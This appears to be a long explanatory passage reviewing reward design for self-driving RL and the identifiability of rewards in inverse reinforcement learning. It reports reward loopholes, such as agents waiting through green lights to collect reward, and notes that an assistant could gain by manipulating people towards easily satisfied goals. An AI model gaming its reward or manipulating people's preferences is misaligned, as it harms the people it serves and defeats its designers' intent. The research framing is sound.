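1. Does the reward include shaping, with no guarantee that the shaping is harmless?
2. Does it rank two drives differently from the way people would?
3. Does it accept more risk than people would?
4. Can the agent collect reward through behaviour that nobody wants?
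5. Does it leave out something that matters, such as the passengers' experience?
6. Does it count the same outcome twice?
7. Did the designers tune it by watching how well trained agents performed?
8. Does the paper leave out part of the task description?

Thirteen of the 19 papers shaped their rewards, and two more arguably did. Some rewarded the car for overtaking, while others penalized it for leaving the centre of its lane, changing lanes or turning the wheel. These are reasonable rules of thumb, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Eight of the 13 were among the ten papers studied closely, and none of those eight separated the shaping terms from the true reward or discussed a guarantee such as the one potential-based shaping offers. One of them, on a racing game, reported that its car missed the best line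 partly because the reward kept it in the middle of the track.

Researchers on eight papers described how they designed their rewards, and all had used trial and error. Knox and colleagues suspect this is why they found no blatant loopholes, such as driving in circles, since a designer who saw one would have removed it. Designers using trial and error can easily miss a fault that doesn't show in the behaviour of the agents they watch.

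### A crash halfway against a parked car

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared the returns in two cases. In one, everything goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other the car never moves. They could estimate both returns for nine of the ten papers, and seven of those nine reward functions gave the crash the higher return.

| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
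|---|---|---|---|
| Driving among pedestrians (LeTS-Drive) | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| City driving (original CARLA reward) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| City driving (CIRL) | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| City driving with a motion planner | 174.8 | −3,711 | 549.6 |
| City driving with traffic lights | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Motorway driving | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
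| Racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |

(For LeTS-Drive, the table gives the crash return that follows from the paper's reward formula. Knox and colleagues print −515.71, which leaves out the car's speed and does not produce the risk they report.)

The cause is the same one that misled Booth's participants. Rewards for progress add up at every step, while a crash is penalized only once. CIRL adds the car's speed in km/h to the reward every tenth of a second and subtracts 100 for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian. At 60 km/h, the car makes up for that penalty in under a fifth of a second. The original reward for CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, adds 1 per metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 for total damage to the car, which equals the reward for driving a fiftieth of a millimetre.

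These returns are estimates, because Knox and colleagues often had to assume a trip of 1 km and they ignored discounting. But most of the gaps are so wide that other reasonable assumptions would probably not close them. The racing game should probably not count, since its crashes don't hurt anyone.

All nine rewards still rank a safe arrival highest, so a car that could drive perfectly would have no reason to crash. The fault matters for a car that can't drive perfectly, because seven of the rewards would rank setting off above staying put even if every trip ended in a collision.

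### How many kilometres per crash a reward accepts

The other two rewards rank the three drives correctly, but they could still accept too much risk. The third check measures how much. Suppose a trip succeeds with probability p and otherwise ends in a crash halfway. The reward is indifferent between setting off and staying parked when

G(idle) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash),

where G is the return of each drive. Solving for p gives

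p = (G(idle) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash)).

If the car succeeds more often than this, the reward favours driving. At the indifference point there are p/(1 − p) successful trips for every crash, plus the half trip that ends in the crash itself, so

km per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a trip.

Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* uses the same returns as Muslimani and colleagues' driving example: 10 for success, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. If p is the probability of success, driving and staying parked have the same expected return when 0 = 10p − 50(1 − p), which gives p = 50/60, or 0.83. That is five successful trips per crash. If each full trip is 10 km long and the trip that ends in a crash counts as 5 km, a car that crashes once every 5 × 10 + 5 = 55 km does as well under this reward function as one that stays parked.

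Now suppose that people will tolerate only one crash per 500,000 km. The car must then complete 49,999.5 trips for each crash. Each completed trip has a return of 10, so the crash return has to be −499,995, about ten thousand times the original −50. If trips were 1 km long, the original returns would make one crash every 5.5 km acceptable, so a designer cannot tell whether a crash penalty is large enough without knowing how far the car will drive on each trip.

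Training software also often clips rewards to a narrow range, which can shrink a penalty of that size. If it clips them to between −1 and 1, the penalty for a crash is only as large as the reward for arriving. One crash per 15 km is then acceptable under the reward function, however large a penalty the designer wrote.

For the intersection reward, p is 0.83 and the trip is about 20 metres long, so it allows one crash per 110 metres. LeTS-Drive, the strictest of the nine, allows one per 1.02 km. Knox and colleagues estimate that this is 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. The estimate is rough, since it multiplies the police-reported crash rate for that age group by 37 to account for alcohol. However, it would have to be wrong by a factor of 2,000 to change the conclusion that none of the nine rewards requires safer driving than a drunk teenager's.

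One way to choose a better penalty for crashes is to express every part of the reward in money. Knox and colleagues point out that the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. If a 10 km trip is worth $10 and a parked car nothing, a reward using that figure favors driving over staying parked as long as there is less than one fatal crash per 11.6 million km. People can then debate whether that rate is too high or too low.

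### Whether a large penalty keeps the car parked

There is a practical argument for mild crash penalties. An untrained car crashes constantly, so if the penalty is very large, the algorithm correctly learns that the car is not safe enough to drive. The car then stays parked and never improves.

Knox and colleagues reply that the penalty that works in training depends on how well the car currently drives, but the true reward should not. They suggest setting the true reward to match the level of risk people accept, then starting training with a smaller crash penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. The smaller penalty is then a temporary form of reward shaping. They also suggest starting with a policy that already drives well. They tested neither idea and left it to others to show that a car can learn from a reward that passes their checks.

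Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) encountered the same problem in *CaRL* and kept the collision penalty small. At each step, the car earns the percentage of the route it completed in that step, reduced by a factor for offences such as speeding. A collision ends the drive and subtracts 1 point. They chose this figure so that early in training the car does not score worse by driving than by staying parked. A car that crashes halfway therefore earns about 49 points and a parked car earns 0, so the reward fails the second check, as the older ones did.

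CaRL's reward does, however, close a loophole in an earlier reward from a system called Roach. Roach rewarded the car for matching a desired speed, which is zero at a red light. Some agents learned to wait through the green light and collect the reward for standing at the next red one. CaRL's reward is limited to 100 points per route, so agents gain nothing by waiting.

Jaeger and colleagues measured driving score, the percentage of the route completed, reduced for every infraction. CaRL's simple reward was harder to learn from than Roach's when the algorithm updated the policy on small batches of experience, leading to a score of 21 compared with 34. With batches four times as large, CaRL's score rose to 38 and Roach's fell to 2. After 300 million training samples, CaRL reached 64, compared with 22 for the original Roach system. A planner with hand-written rules scored 73, but it received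 information about upcoming hazards that no real car would have.

Giving equal reward for equal progress has a flaw that Knox and colleagues had already described. A car that always stops halfway gets as much reward as one that completes half its trips and declines the rest, although they would prefer a taxi service that behaved like the second car.

*Apollo World* (2026) instead starts with a good policy, which it gets by training a driving model on recorded behaviour. It then adds penalties for collisions, insufficient clearance and slow progress. Further terms keep the model close to that initial policy. This approach should make the car less likely to learn to stay parked, but it does not determine how large the collision penalty should be.

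### Hand-written driving rewards since the review

Later reviews suggest that design habits have changed little. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that most papers add up terms for safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules, sometimes with hand-tuned weights. Many give the same penalty for a gentle bump as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. None adapts its reward to the driving context, such as the weather or the type of road.

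Abouelazm and colleagues also describe a car stuck behind an obstacle. If every second of waiting is penalized, the total penalty eventually exceeds the penalty for ramming the obstacle. The intersection reward from the table subtracts 0.05 per second of waiting and 10 for a crash, so this would happen after 200 seconds, and only the 20-second time limit on each drive prevents it.

*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) surveyed about 100 papers that used CARLA. The most common reward terms were collision penalties, speed control and distance from the centre of the lane. Knox and colleagues count the last of these as shaping. Designers also still set reward values by trial and error. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses values of 2 for respecting traffic rules, 10 for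 unsafe behaviour and 50 for severe violations, chosen "after empirical fine-tuning".

Abouelazm and colleagues found no framework for validating driving rewards except Knox and colleagues' checks, which they considered impractical to do by hand in complex traffic. Two projects have automated similar checks. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) represents the reward as a small state machine and uses a verification program to search for violations of stated rules. One rule is that gains in comfort or progress must never make up for a loss of safety. If the program finds a sequence of events that breaks a rule, the designer can repair the reward before training starts.

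In the other project, *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a language model writes many candidate rewards for a racing game, and the system discards those that disagree most with stored preferences between earlier drives. This applies the second check to many rewards at once and gives each a score instead of a pass or fail. But many of the preferences come from a vision-language model, which can interpret video as well as text, so the check depends on how well that model judges driving.

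### Rewards learned from drivers and raters

Some researchers infer the reward from human driving instead of writing it themselves, as Abbeel and Ng did on a simulated highway in 2004. *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025) trains a driving network against a second network that learns to distinguish its driving from a human's. The driving network is rewarded when the second network classifies its driving as human. *Inverse RL Scene Dynamics Learning for Nonlinear Predictive Control in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) infers a reward from a human driver's recorded controls and from radar and lidar readings of the surroundings.

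Learned reward functions still need to be checked, but Knox and colleagues note that there is no apparent way to evaluate one without already knowing the true reward. *QuickLAP* (2025) avoids this problem by using a simulated person with known reward weights, who corrects the car when it comes too close to a traffic cone and explains the correction in words. The system recovered the weights more accurately than rival methods did. This is good evidence that the inference works, but the same comparison would not be possible with a real passenger, whose weights are unknown.

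Other projects learn from comparisons. In *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), annotators see two drives and choose the one whose actions are more ethically appropriate. The paper fits a reward model R to these choices using the Boltzmann choice model with β = 1. A reward learned this way could easily pass the second check, because annotators who see a crash and a parked car will choose the parked car.

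The third check is harder to pass. If R puts the parked car 10 points above the crash, the choice model predicts that annotators will choose the parked car 99.995% of the time. Raising the gap to 500,000 points barely improves the prediction, so fitting R to the data does little to widen the gap further. Comparisons between single drives can show that a crash is worse than staying parked, but not that it is 50,000 times as bad as a successful trip is good. To establish that ratio, people would have to compare drivers with different crash rates, such as the driver in Muslimani and colleagues' example who crashes on one trip in ten.

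The largest public set of human judgements on road driving comes from the robotaxi company Waymo. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) contains 4,021 recordings of situations that make up less than 0.03% of normal driving, such as a scooter falling into the road. For a subset of them, trained raters scored three possible five-second trajectories. Each trajectory starts with 10 points. It loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency, and raters may deduct more when faults coincide. A driving model receives the score of the rated trajectory closest to its plan. The score falls as the plan strays from that trajectory, but never below 4.

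Researchers soon used this score as a reward. Poutine, a model trained on it, scored 7.986 on the benchmark. AutoVLA, a similar model trained to stay close to the recorded drive, scored 7.556. Xu and colleagues attribute most of the difference between the two models' gains from reinforcement learning to the reward. However, the models also used different training data, and a third model, HMVLM, scored 7.736 without reinforcement learning. Poutine would also be expected to do well on the measure it was trained to maximise. Its score was still competitive in 2026, when *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* listed two methods with lower scores, 7.84 and 7.856, among the ten best published.

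Two later projects made more controlled comparisons. *VL-DPO* (2026) has a vision-language model compare trajectories and trains the driving model directly on the results, without a reward function. This raised the rater score by 11.94% over the original model and by 4.07% over a version that imitated the trajectories people had rated highest. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained several systems on the same Waymo data with rater scores as the reward, and its own method improved the most on scenes held out of training. Because this compares training methods, it gives little evidence about whether the reward is right.

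No published study appears to have applied all of Knox and colleagues' checks to a learned reward for road driving. Xu and colleagues instead validated the rater score by showing that it rose from 7.14 to 7.39 as they gave a model relevant training data, more cameras and more attempts at each plan, and by inspecting individual examples. Neither test shows how heavily the score penalizes a crash relative to excessive caution.

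The indifference formula gives a rough estimate of how much risk these scores make acceptable. A perfect plan scores 10, one whose only fault is needless braking scores 9, and the worst possible plan scores 4. If p is the chance of the perfect plan, solving 9 = 10p + 4(1 − p) gives p = 5/6. A car trained to maximise the expected score would therefore accept up to a one-in-six chance of the worst result, which could be a collision, to avoid braking unnecessarily. Raters can deduct extra points for a plan with several faults, but the floor of 4 limits how far even the worst crash can lower the score.

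## Ng and Russell's inverse problem: many rewards fit the same behaviour

The projects that infer a reward from recorded driving are attempts at inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which looks for a reward function that explains observed behaviour. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) recounts that Kalman raised the idea in 1964 for controllers that minimise a quadratic cost, and that economists in the 1970s used similar methods to estimate utility functions. Russell (1998) brought it to machine learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, as the problem of finding the reward function an agent is optimising, given a model of its environment and records of its sensory inputs and its behaviour in a variety of circumstances.

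Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, distinguish between users who want a machine to imitate an expert and users who want to know what a person prefers. For imitation, a wrong reward is good enough if it produces the right behaviour. Acting on a person's behalf in a new situation requires the reward itself to be right, at least in the respects that matter there.

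### When a reward fits

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out exactly which reward functions make a given policy optimal. They assumed that the expert behaves optimally and that the transition function is known. In the basic case, the reward R depends only on the state.

Let P_π be the table of transition probabilities when the expert acts, with one row for each current state and one column for each next state. Let P_a be the same table for an agent that always takes action a. The values v of the states under the expert's policy satisfy v = R + γP_π v, so v = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal if no other action leads to a better next state on average. For every action a, and in every state, this requires

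(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

The inverse matrix turns rewards into values, and the first bracket compares where the expert's action leads with where action a leads. The reward for the current state drops out because the agent receives it whichever action it takes.

Any constant reward, including zero everywhere, passes this test because it makes every policy optimal. The inequalities are also linear, so doubling a reward that fits, or adding two that fit, gives another that fits.

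Suppose there are two states, A and B, and from either one the agent can stay or move to the other. The discount factor is 0.9. The expert moves from A to B and stays there. B is then worth R(B) × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 10R(B), and A is worth R(A) + 0.9 × 10R(B) = R(A) + 9R(B). The condition requires B to be worth at least as much as A, which simplifies to R(B) ≥ R(A). The reward pairs (R(A), R(B)) = (0, 1), (0, 100), (−50, −49) and (7, 7) all fit, and watching the expert for longer will not rule any of them out.

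Now suppose that moving from A to B incurs a one-off penalty of 20. With rewards (0, 1), moving is worth 9 − 20 = −11 and staying in A is worth 0, so the agent should stay. With (0, 100), moving is worth 900 − 20 = 880, so it should move. Moving is worthwhile only if R(B) exceeds R(A) by more than 20/9, or about 2.2, and we can't tell from the expert's behaviour whether it does.

### Choosing one reward by linear programming

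To pick a single reward from the set, Ng and Russell added two rules of thumb. The reward should make the expert's action better than the next best action by as wide a margin as possible, and it should be simple, with zeros in most states. In the notation above, their method maximises

Σₛ minₐ [(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R](s) − λ Σₛ |R(s)|,

where the minimum runs over the actions the expert did not take. R must satisfy the optimality condition and stay between −R_max and R_max, since otherwise the margins could grow without limit. The number λ sets how much simplicity counts. This is a linear programme, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly.

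In the two-state example, the margin is R(B) − R(A) in both states, so the method maximises 2(R(B) − R(A)) − λ(|R(A)| + |R(B)|). If λ is above 2, the solution is R(A) = R(B) = 0, which is useless. If λ is below 2, the solution is R(A) = −R_max and R(B) = R_max. An agent trained on this reward would refuse to pay the charge of 20 if R_max = 1, but would pay it if R_max = 100. The expert did the same thing in both cases, so the agent's decision depends entirely on the designer's choice of R_max.

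Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, advise users to choose any positive bound, because it changes only the size of the non-zero rewards. This works for an agent that stays in the same environment, since multiplying all rewards by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged. But the choice of bound matters once somebody adds a cost in fixed units, such as a toll.

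Ng and Russell tested their algorithms on three small problems, and the programmer Shaz-5 later repeated the tests in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*. The first was a 5 × 5 grid in which the agent travels from the lower left corner to the upper right, with a 30% chance at each step of moving in a random direction. The second was mountain car, in which the true reward is −1 per step until a car reaches the top of a hill. For this problem, the algorithm had to build the reward from 26 bell-shaped functions of the car's position. The third was a continuous version of the grid, with a reward of 1 in one corner square and 0 elsewhere. In the repeat runs, the recovered reward closely matched the true one on the first grid and captured the structure of the true reward for mountain car, while the results on the continuous grid were "reasonable".

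For the continuous grid, the algorithm has only sampled trajectories from the expert, not the expert's whole policy. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that the algorithm writes the reward as a weighted sum of features and starts from a random policy. It then looks for weights under which the expert does better than every policy tried so far, computes the best policy for those weights, adds that policy to the ones tried, and repeats. Feature matching, the method behind the helicopter flights in the next case, uses a similar loop.

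Modern software makes the original programme easy to run on larger problems. Zhu and colleagues applied it to a 16 × 16 grid where 10% of moves went astray. The programme took 1.65 seconds, and the best policy under the recovered reward matched the true best policy in 94% of states. The recovered reward was less exact. Its cosine similarity to the true reward was 0.85, where 1 means a perfect match up to scale and a random guess would score about 0.

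All of these experts behaved perfectly. Suppose instead that someone in the two-state example keeps moving back and forth, perhaps because they have an errand in each place. Going from A to B implies that B is worth at least as much as A, and going back implies the reverse. Only constant rewards satisfy both, and the simplest of these is zero. Zhu and colleagues had this problem with a simulated snake that chases one piece of food after another. They split its path into stretches with one target each and inferred a separate reward for each stretch. They told the algorithm where each stretch began, which an observer of real behaviour would have to work out.

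### Watching an expert in two settings

A perfect expert shows which action is best but not by how much. An expert who sometimes takes the second-best action gives away more, because the frequency of such choices depends on how much worse they are. Cao and colleagues study an expert of this kind, who maximises the reward plus a bonus for keeping their actions unpredictable. (Entropy is the measure of unpredictability, so the literature calls such experts entropy-regularised. Maximum entropy IRL, which the case on Google Maps describes, is closely related.) The expert takes action a in state s with probability

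π(a|s) = exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))),

where Q(s, a) is the value of taking a and continuing as usual, V(s) is the value of the state, both including the bonus, and a larger β means a smaller bonus. This is the Boltzmann choice model applied to each action.

Cao and colleagues proved that the rewards that fit such an expert are exactly those of the form

R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s, a, s′)v(s′),

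where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and v can be any function of the state. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The expert's choice frequencies fix n(k − 1) of them, because the frequencies in each state must add up to 1, and n numbers remain free. The free part has the same form as potential-based shaping, with −v as the potential.

Two rewards for the two-state world illustrate what this leaves open. They now depend on the move:

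| Move | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | −1 |
| A to B | 1 | −9 |
| B to A | 0 | 9 |
| B to B | 1 | 1 |

The second reward is the first plus shaping with Φ(A) = 10, Φ(B) = 0 and γ = 0.9. With β = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, an expert with either reward chooses B 73% of the time from both states. If the discount factor is 0 instead, only the next reward counts. An expert with the first reward still chooses B 73% of the time, but one with the second chooses A 99.97% of the time.

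Cao and colleagues proved that an observer who sees the same reward pursued under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to an added constant. Two settings are sufficiently different if adding a constant is the only change to the reward that would leave the behaviour the same in both. Some pairs of settings fail this test, and in pairs that barely pass it, small errors in the estimated choice frequencies can cause large errors in the inferred reward. The observer must also know β and both discount factors. In practice, it would be hard to find two people who share a reward function but discount the future at different known rates.

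Changing the environment is more practical. Amin and Singh, in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), consider an experimenter who can build walls in a 10 × 10 maze and watch how the agent's route changes. In their simulations, one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none, and one of their algorithms chose each new maze based on the results from earlier ones. But they assume the expert acts optimally, so even the best series of mazes determines the reward only up to scale and an added constant, and cannot distinguish rewards of (0, 1) from (0, 100).

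### Which ambiguities matter for which use

Often an observer doesn't need the exact reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what each kind of data leaves open, even in unlimited amounts, and which uses of the reward can tolerate it. Some of their results are:

| Data | What stays unknown about the reward |
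|---|---|
| A perfect expert's policy | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| A Boltzmann expert's policy | Potential-based shaping, and how reward is divided among the possible outcomes of an action |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments | Only rewards for transitions that cannot happen |
| Error-free comparisons of trajectory fragments | At least the scale, and in some environments much more |

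The comparisons in the third row follow the Boltzmann choice model with a known β, and they reveal more than error-free comparisons would. If people always pick the better of two options, their answers give only a ranking, which is not enough to decide whether a risk is worth taking. If they make more mistakes when the options are close in value, the error rate also shows how close the options are. This advantage depends on people making exactly the mistakes that the model predicts.

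Almost all of these ambiguities are harmless if the designer wants an optimal policy in the environment where the data came from, but they can cause problems if the environment changes. The exception is the ambiguity left by error-free comparisons, which can cause problems even in the original environment if it has chance events.

Suppose an action leads to state X or state Y with equal probability. An expert's choices reveal only the action's average reward, so rewards of 10 for reaching X and 0 for reaching Y fit those choices as well as 5 and 5, or 0 and 10. If the action always leads to X in a new environment, its reward there could be 10, 5 or 0. Skalse and colleagues proved that wherever the new transition probabilities differ from the old ones, the data place no limit on the expected reward. A robot that learns a reward in a simulator with slightly wrong physics faces this problem.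 A designer can rule out this particular ambiguity if they are sure that the reward depends only on the current state and action, and not on the state the action leads to.

### Goals and irrationality

These results all assume that the observer knows how the expert turns a reward into behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer can learn without knowing this. They describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is the person's reward function and p is their planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, forgetfulness and bias. The observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R).

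Let p be a perfect planner, and let −p be a planner that always takes the worst possible action for its reward. Then −p with reward −R behaves exactly like p with reward R. In the two-state world, a person who goes to B could either like B and plan perfectly or hate B and plan as badly as possible.

The charge of 20 does not distinguish the two people. If B is worth 1 per step to the first person, they stay in A to avoid the charge. For the second person, the signs are reversed, so the charge is a gain of 20 and B is a loss of 1 per step. Moving would be the best option, but this person picks the worst one and so also stays in A. The two behave identically in every environment, so further observation, which resolved the ambiguity for Cao and colleagues, cannot help.

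Behaviour alone rules out no reward function, because for any reward function R there is a planner that ignores R and outputs the person's actual policy. Hedging against this uncertainty helps an assistant little. Whatever policy it follows, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst policy could lose under any reward function.

A preference for simple explanations can't separate a person's goals from their exact opposites, so it doesn't rule out the perverse planner. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. By this measure, (−p, −R) is hardly more complex than (p, R), because adding a couple of minus signs to a program for one gives a program for the other.

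Preferring simpler explanations may even favour absurd ones. One explanation that always fits is that the person gets a reward of 1 for whatever they do in each state and greedily collects it, which implies that nobody has ever made a mistake. This explanation requires only a program for the person's behaviour and a few extra lines. Any other explanation must also generate that behaviour, so none can be much shorter.

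A realistic planner would have to specify more, such as how strongly irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay, and why this effect, called anchoring, seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann, who give this example, argue that much of this information is not in the behaviour, because people's judgements of what counts as rational differ between cultures and can change when someone hears a new argument. They support this conjecture with examples. The result about opposite goals is a proof, although it assumes a programming language in which negation is short to write.

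Their poker example makes the perverse planner seem less far-fetched. Alice has a full house, kings over tens, and only a pair of tens in Bob's hand could beat her. She can call or fold, and she calls. She may want money and have worked out that Bob is unlikely to hold the tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confident play that he does hold them. Both goals lead her to call, though in this hand they are exact opposites. Seeing how she reached the decision could show which goal she has, since she would reason from the cards if she wanted money and from Bob's manner if she wanted to flatter him. One could also watch her play when she knows Bob's hand, but that assumes she then does what serves her goal.

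The choice of planner also matters when the assistant can influence the person. If a manipulative advert gets someone to buy a product, an assistant that assumes people are rational will conclude that they wanted the product. Armstrong and Mindermann show that such an assistant can expect to gain by pushing people towards goals that are easy to satisfy, if it thinks there is a small chance that those goals are genuine.

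### Assuming biases or learning them

People judge each other's goals every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share "normative assumptions", which do not come from observation. Skalse and Abate, in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), describe two ways to give a machine something similar. A researcher can add known biases to the model of the person by hand, or have the machine learn the model from data.

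Evans and colleagues took the first route. They allowed for people who plan only a few steps ahead or who overvalue immediate rewards, and inferred the bias and the preferences together. With such a model, we need not infer that someone who keeps giving in to temptation wants the result. Modelling the bias correctly can even make behaviour more informative. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with a hole near two possible prizes. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever prize they prefer, so their behaviour doesn't reveal their preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the prize they like better.

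Adding biases by hand works only for biases that somebody has identified and described mathematically. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) explored learning the planner instead. One way is to give people tasks with known rewards, learn how they plan, and then use the learned planner to infer their rewards on other tasks. Another is to start with a roughly rational planner and adapt it to the person's behaviour.

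Tasks with known rewards directly address the problem of opposite goals. If someone is playing to reach an exit and heads straight for it, the observer can rule out the perverse planner. But the observer has to assume that people adopt the goal they are given and that they plan the same way in other tasks. The second assumption may fail, since a person who thinks two moves ahead in a puzzle may think decades ahead about a pension. Both assumptions are also normative, though much weaker than perfect rationality.

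### Small errors in the model of the person

No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that the standard models do not guarantee this. They measure the error in the learned reward on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0 the learned and true rewards rank all policies in the same order, and by 0.5 the two rewards are close to unrelated.

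If the observer is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or the transition function, the error in the inferred reward can reach 0.5, however small the mistake. The error can also be very large when the person's behaviour deviates slightly from what the model predicts. A wrong β is harmless by this measure, because it changes only the scale of the reward.

The two-state world shows how an error of 0.01 can do this. The person's true reward is 1 for every move that ends in B and 0 for every move that ends in A, and their discount factor is 0.9. The observer believes it is 0.91. Among the rewards that fit under this belief is the true one plus shaping with Φ(A) = 1,000 and Φ(B) = 0:

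| Move | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | −90 |
| A to B | 1 | −999 |
| B to A | 0 | 910 |
| B to B | 1 | 1 |

With a discount factor of 0.91, the shaping cancels out and an agent trained on the learned reward goes to B. With the person's real discount factor of 0.9, the shaping does not quite cancel, and each move that ends in A gains an extra 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. This outweighs the reward of 1 for B, so the agent goes to A and stays there.

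Few designers would accept a learned reward with numbers like these, but the proofs concern the worst reward that fits, not the typical one. Skalse and Abate suggest that searching only plausible rewards might avoid the problem, as long as the true reward is among them. But mistakes about discounting are hard to avoid, since published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a longer analysis, finds the same sensitivity in any model whose predictions do not change under potential-based shaping. Most models in use have this property.

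### Demonstrators who are still learning

Most models of the demonstrator also assume a fixed policy. Someone new to a film service may watch a bit of everything before discovering that they like thrillers, and an algorithm that treats every choice as expert behaviour will give the early ones too much weight. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied what an observer can infer from people who are still learning what they like, when those people can see their own rewards but the observer sees only their actions.

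They first assumed only that the learner's average loss per step, compared with always acting optimally, shrinks towards zero. The observer can then learn the best action by predicting that it is whatever the learner did last. The observer's total loss exceeds the learner's by at most the number of states. But no method can guarantee to recover the rewards. A viewer who settles on thrillers may like them slightly more than comedies, with rewards of 0 for comedies and 1 for thrillers, or much more, with rewards of 0 and 100.

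The observer can learn more if the person follows the Boltzmann choice model and their own estimates of the rewards become accurate over time. Such a person never stops occasionally choosing worse options. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that counting how often the person chooses each option then gives increasingly accurate estimates of the rewards. The observer still needs to know β, and also the total of the rewards, because adding a constant to all of them would not change the choices.

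### Demonstrators who know they are teaching

In the methods described so far, the person acts as if nobody were watching. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, treats the person and the robot as partners. Both receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. Researchers now usually call such problems assistance games. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that the person may choose an action partly to teach the robot, and that the robot should account for this when interpreting the action.

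Suppose a free road and a toll road both lead to B. A person could take the toll road once, and pay the toll of 20, to show the robot that B is worth far more than 1. Standard IRL would treat this as a mistake, or as a sign that the person likes toll roads. A robot that expects to be taught could take it as evidence of how much B is worth, and pay the toll itself when the free road closes.

The best way for the person to teach and the best way for the robot to interpret the person's actions depend on each other, so a solution has to determine both together. The robot must still assume that the person plans sensibly, which is one of Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions. If the person pays the toll by accident, a robot that interprets the payment as a lesson will draw the wrong conclusion.

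Solving these games takes a lot of computation. *AssistanceZero* (2025) proposes a more scalable method and reports that earlier work mostly used small grid worlds, with about ten or fewer possible reward parameters and artificial goals such as collecting lemons. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* gives an exact solution for games in which a single step can resolve the robot's uncertainty.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) instead lets the person and the robot learn over many rounds. Its algorithms guarantee that average performance approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best achievable. After T rounds, the average shortfall from that level shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T^(1/4), or to 1/√T if they agree at the start on a code that links sequences of human actions to robot policies.

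## Aerobatic helicopters taught by a pilot's flights

Although many rewards fit the same behaviour, a machine can sometimes perform as well as a person without identifying the right one. Abbeel and Ng proved this in 2004 for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. They called learning from an expert "apprenticeship learning". Over the next six years, they and their colleagues taught model helicopters to fly flips, rolls and whole airshows from recordings of a pilot's flights.

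### Matching the expert's feature totals

Abbeel and Ng assume that the designer knows the features φ but not the true weights w\*. Each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1. To describe a policy π, they add up each feature along a trajectory, with the usual discounting, and average these totals over the trajectories the policy might produce. They call the resulting list of numbers, one per feature, the policy's feature expectations:

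μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

Since the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the expected return of the policy is w\* · μ(π). An apprentice with the same feature expectations as the expert therefore earns the same return, whatever the weights are. A near match is nearly as good. If μ_E stands for the expert's feature expectations and the apprentice's are within a distance ε of them, then

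|w\* · μ(π) − w\* · μ_E| ≤ ‖w\*‖ · ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε.

The first step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The second holds because weights whose sizes add up to at most 1 form a vector of length at most 1.

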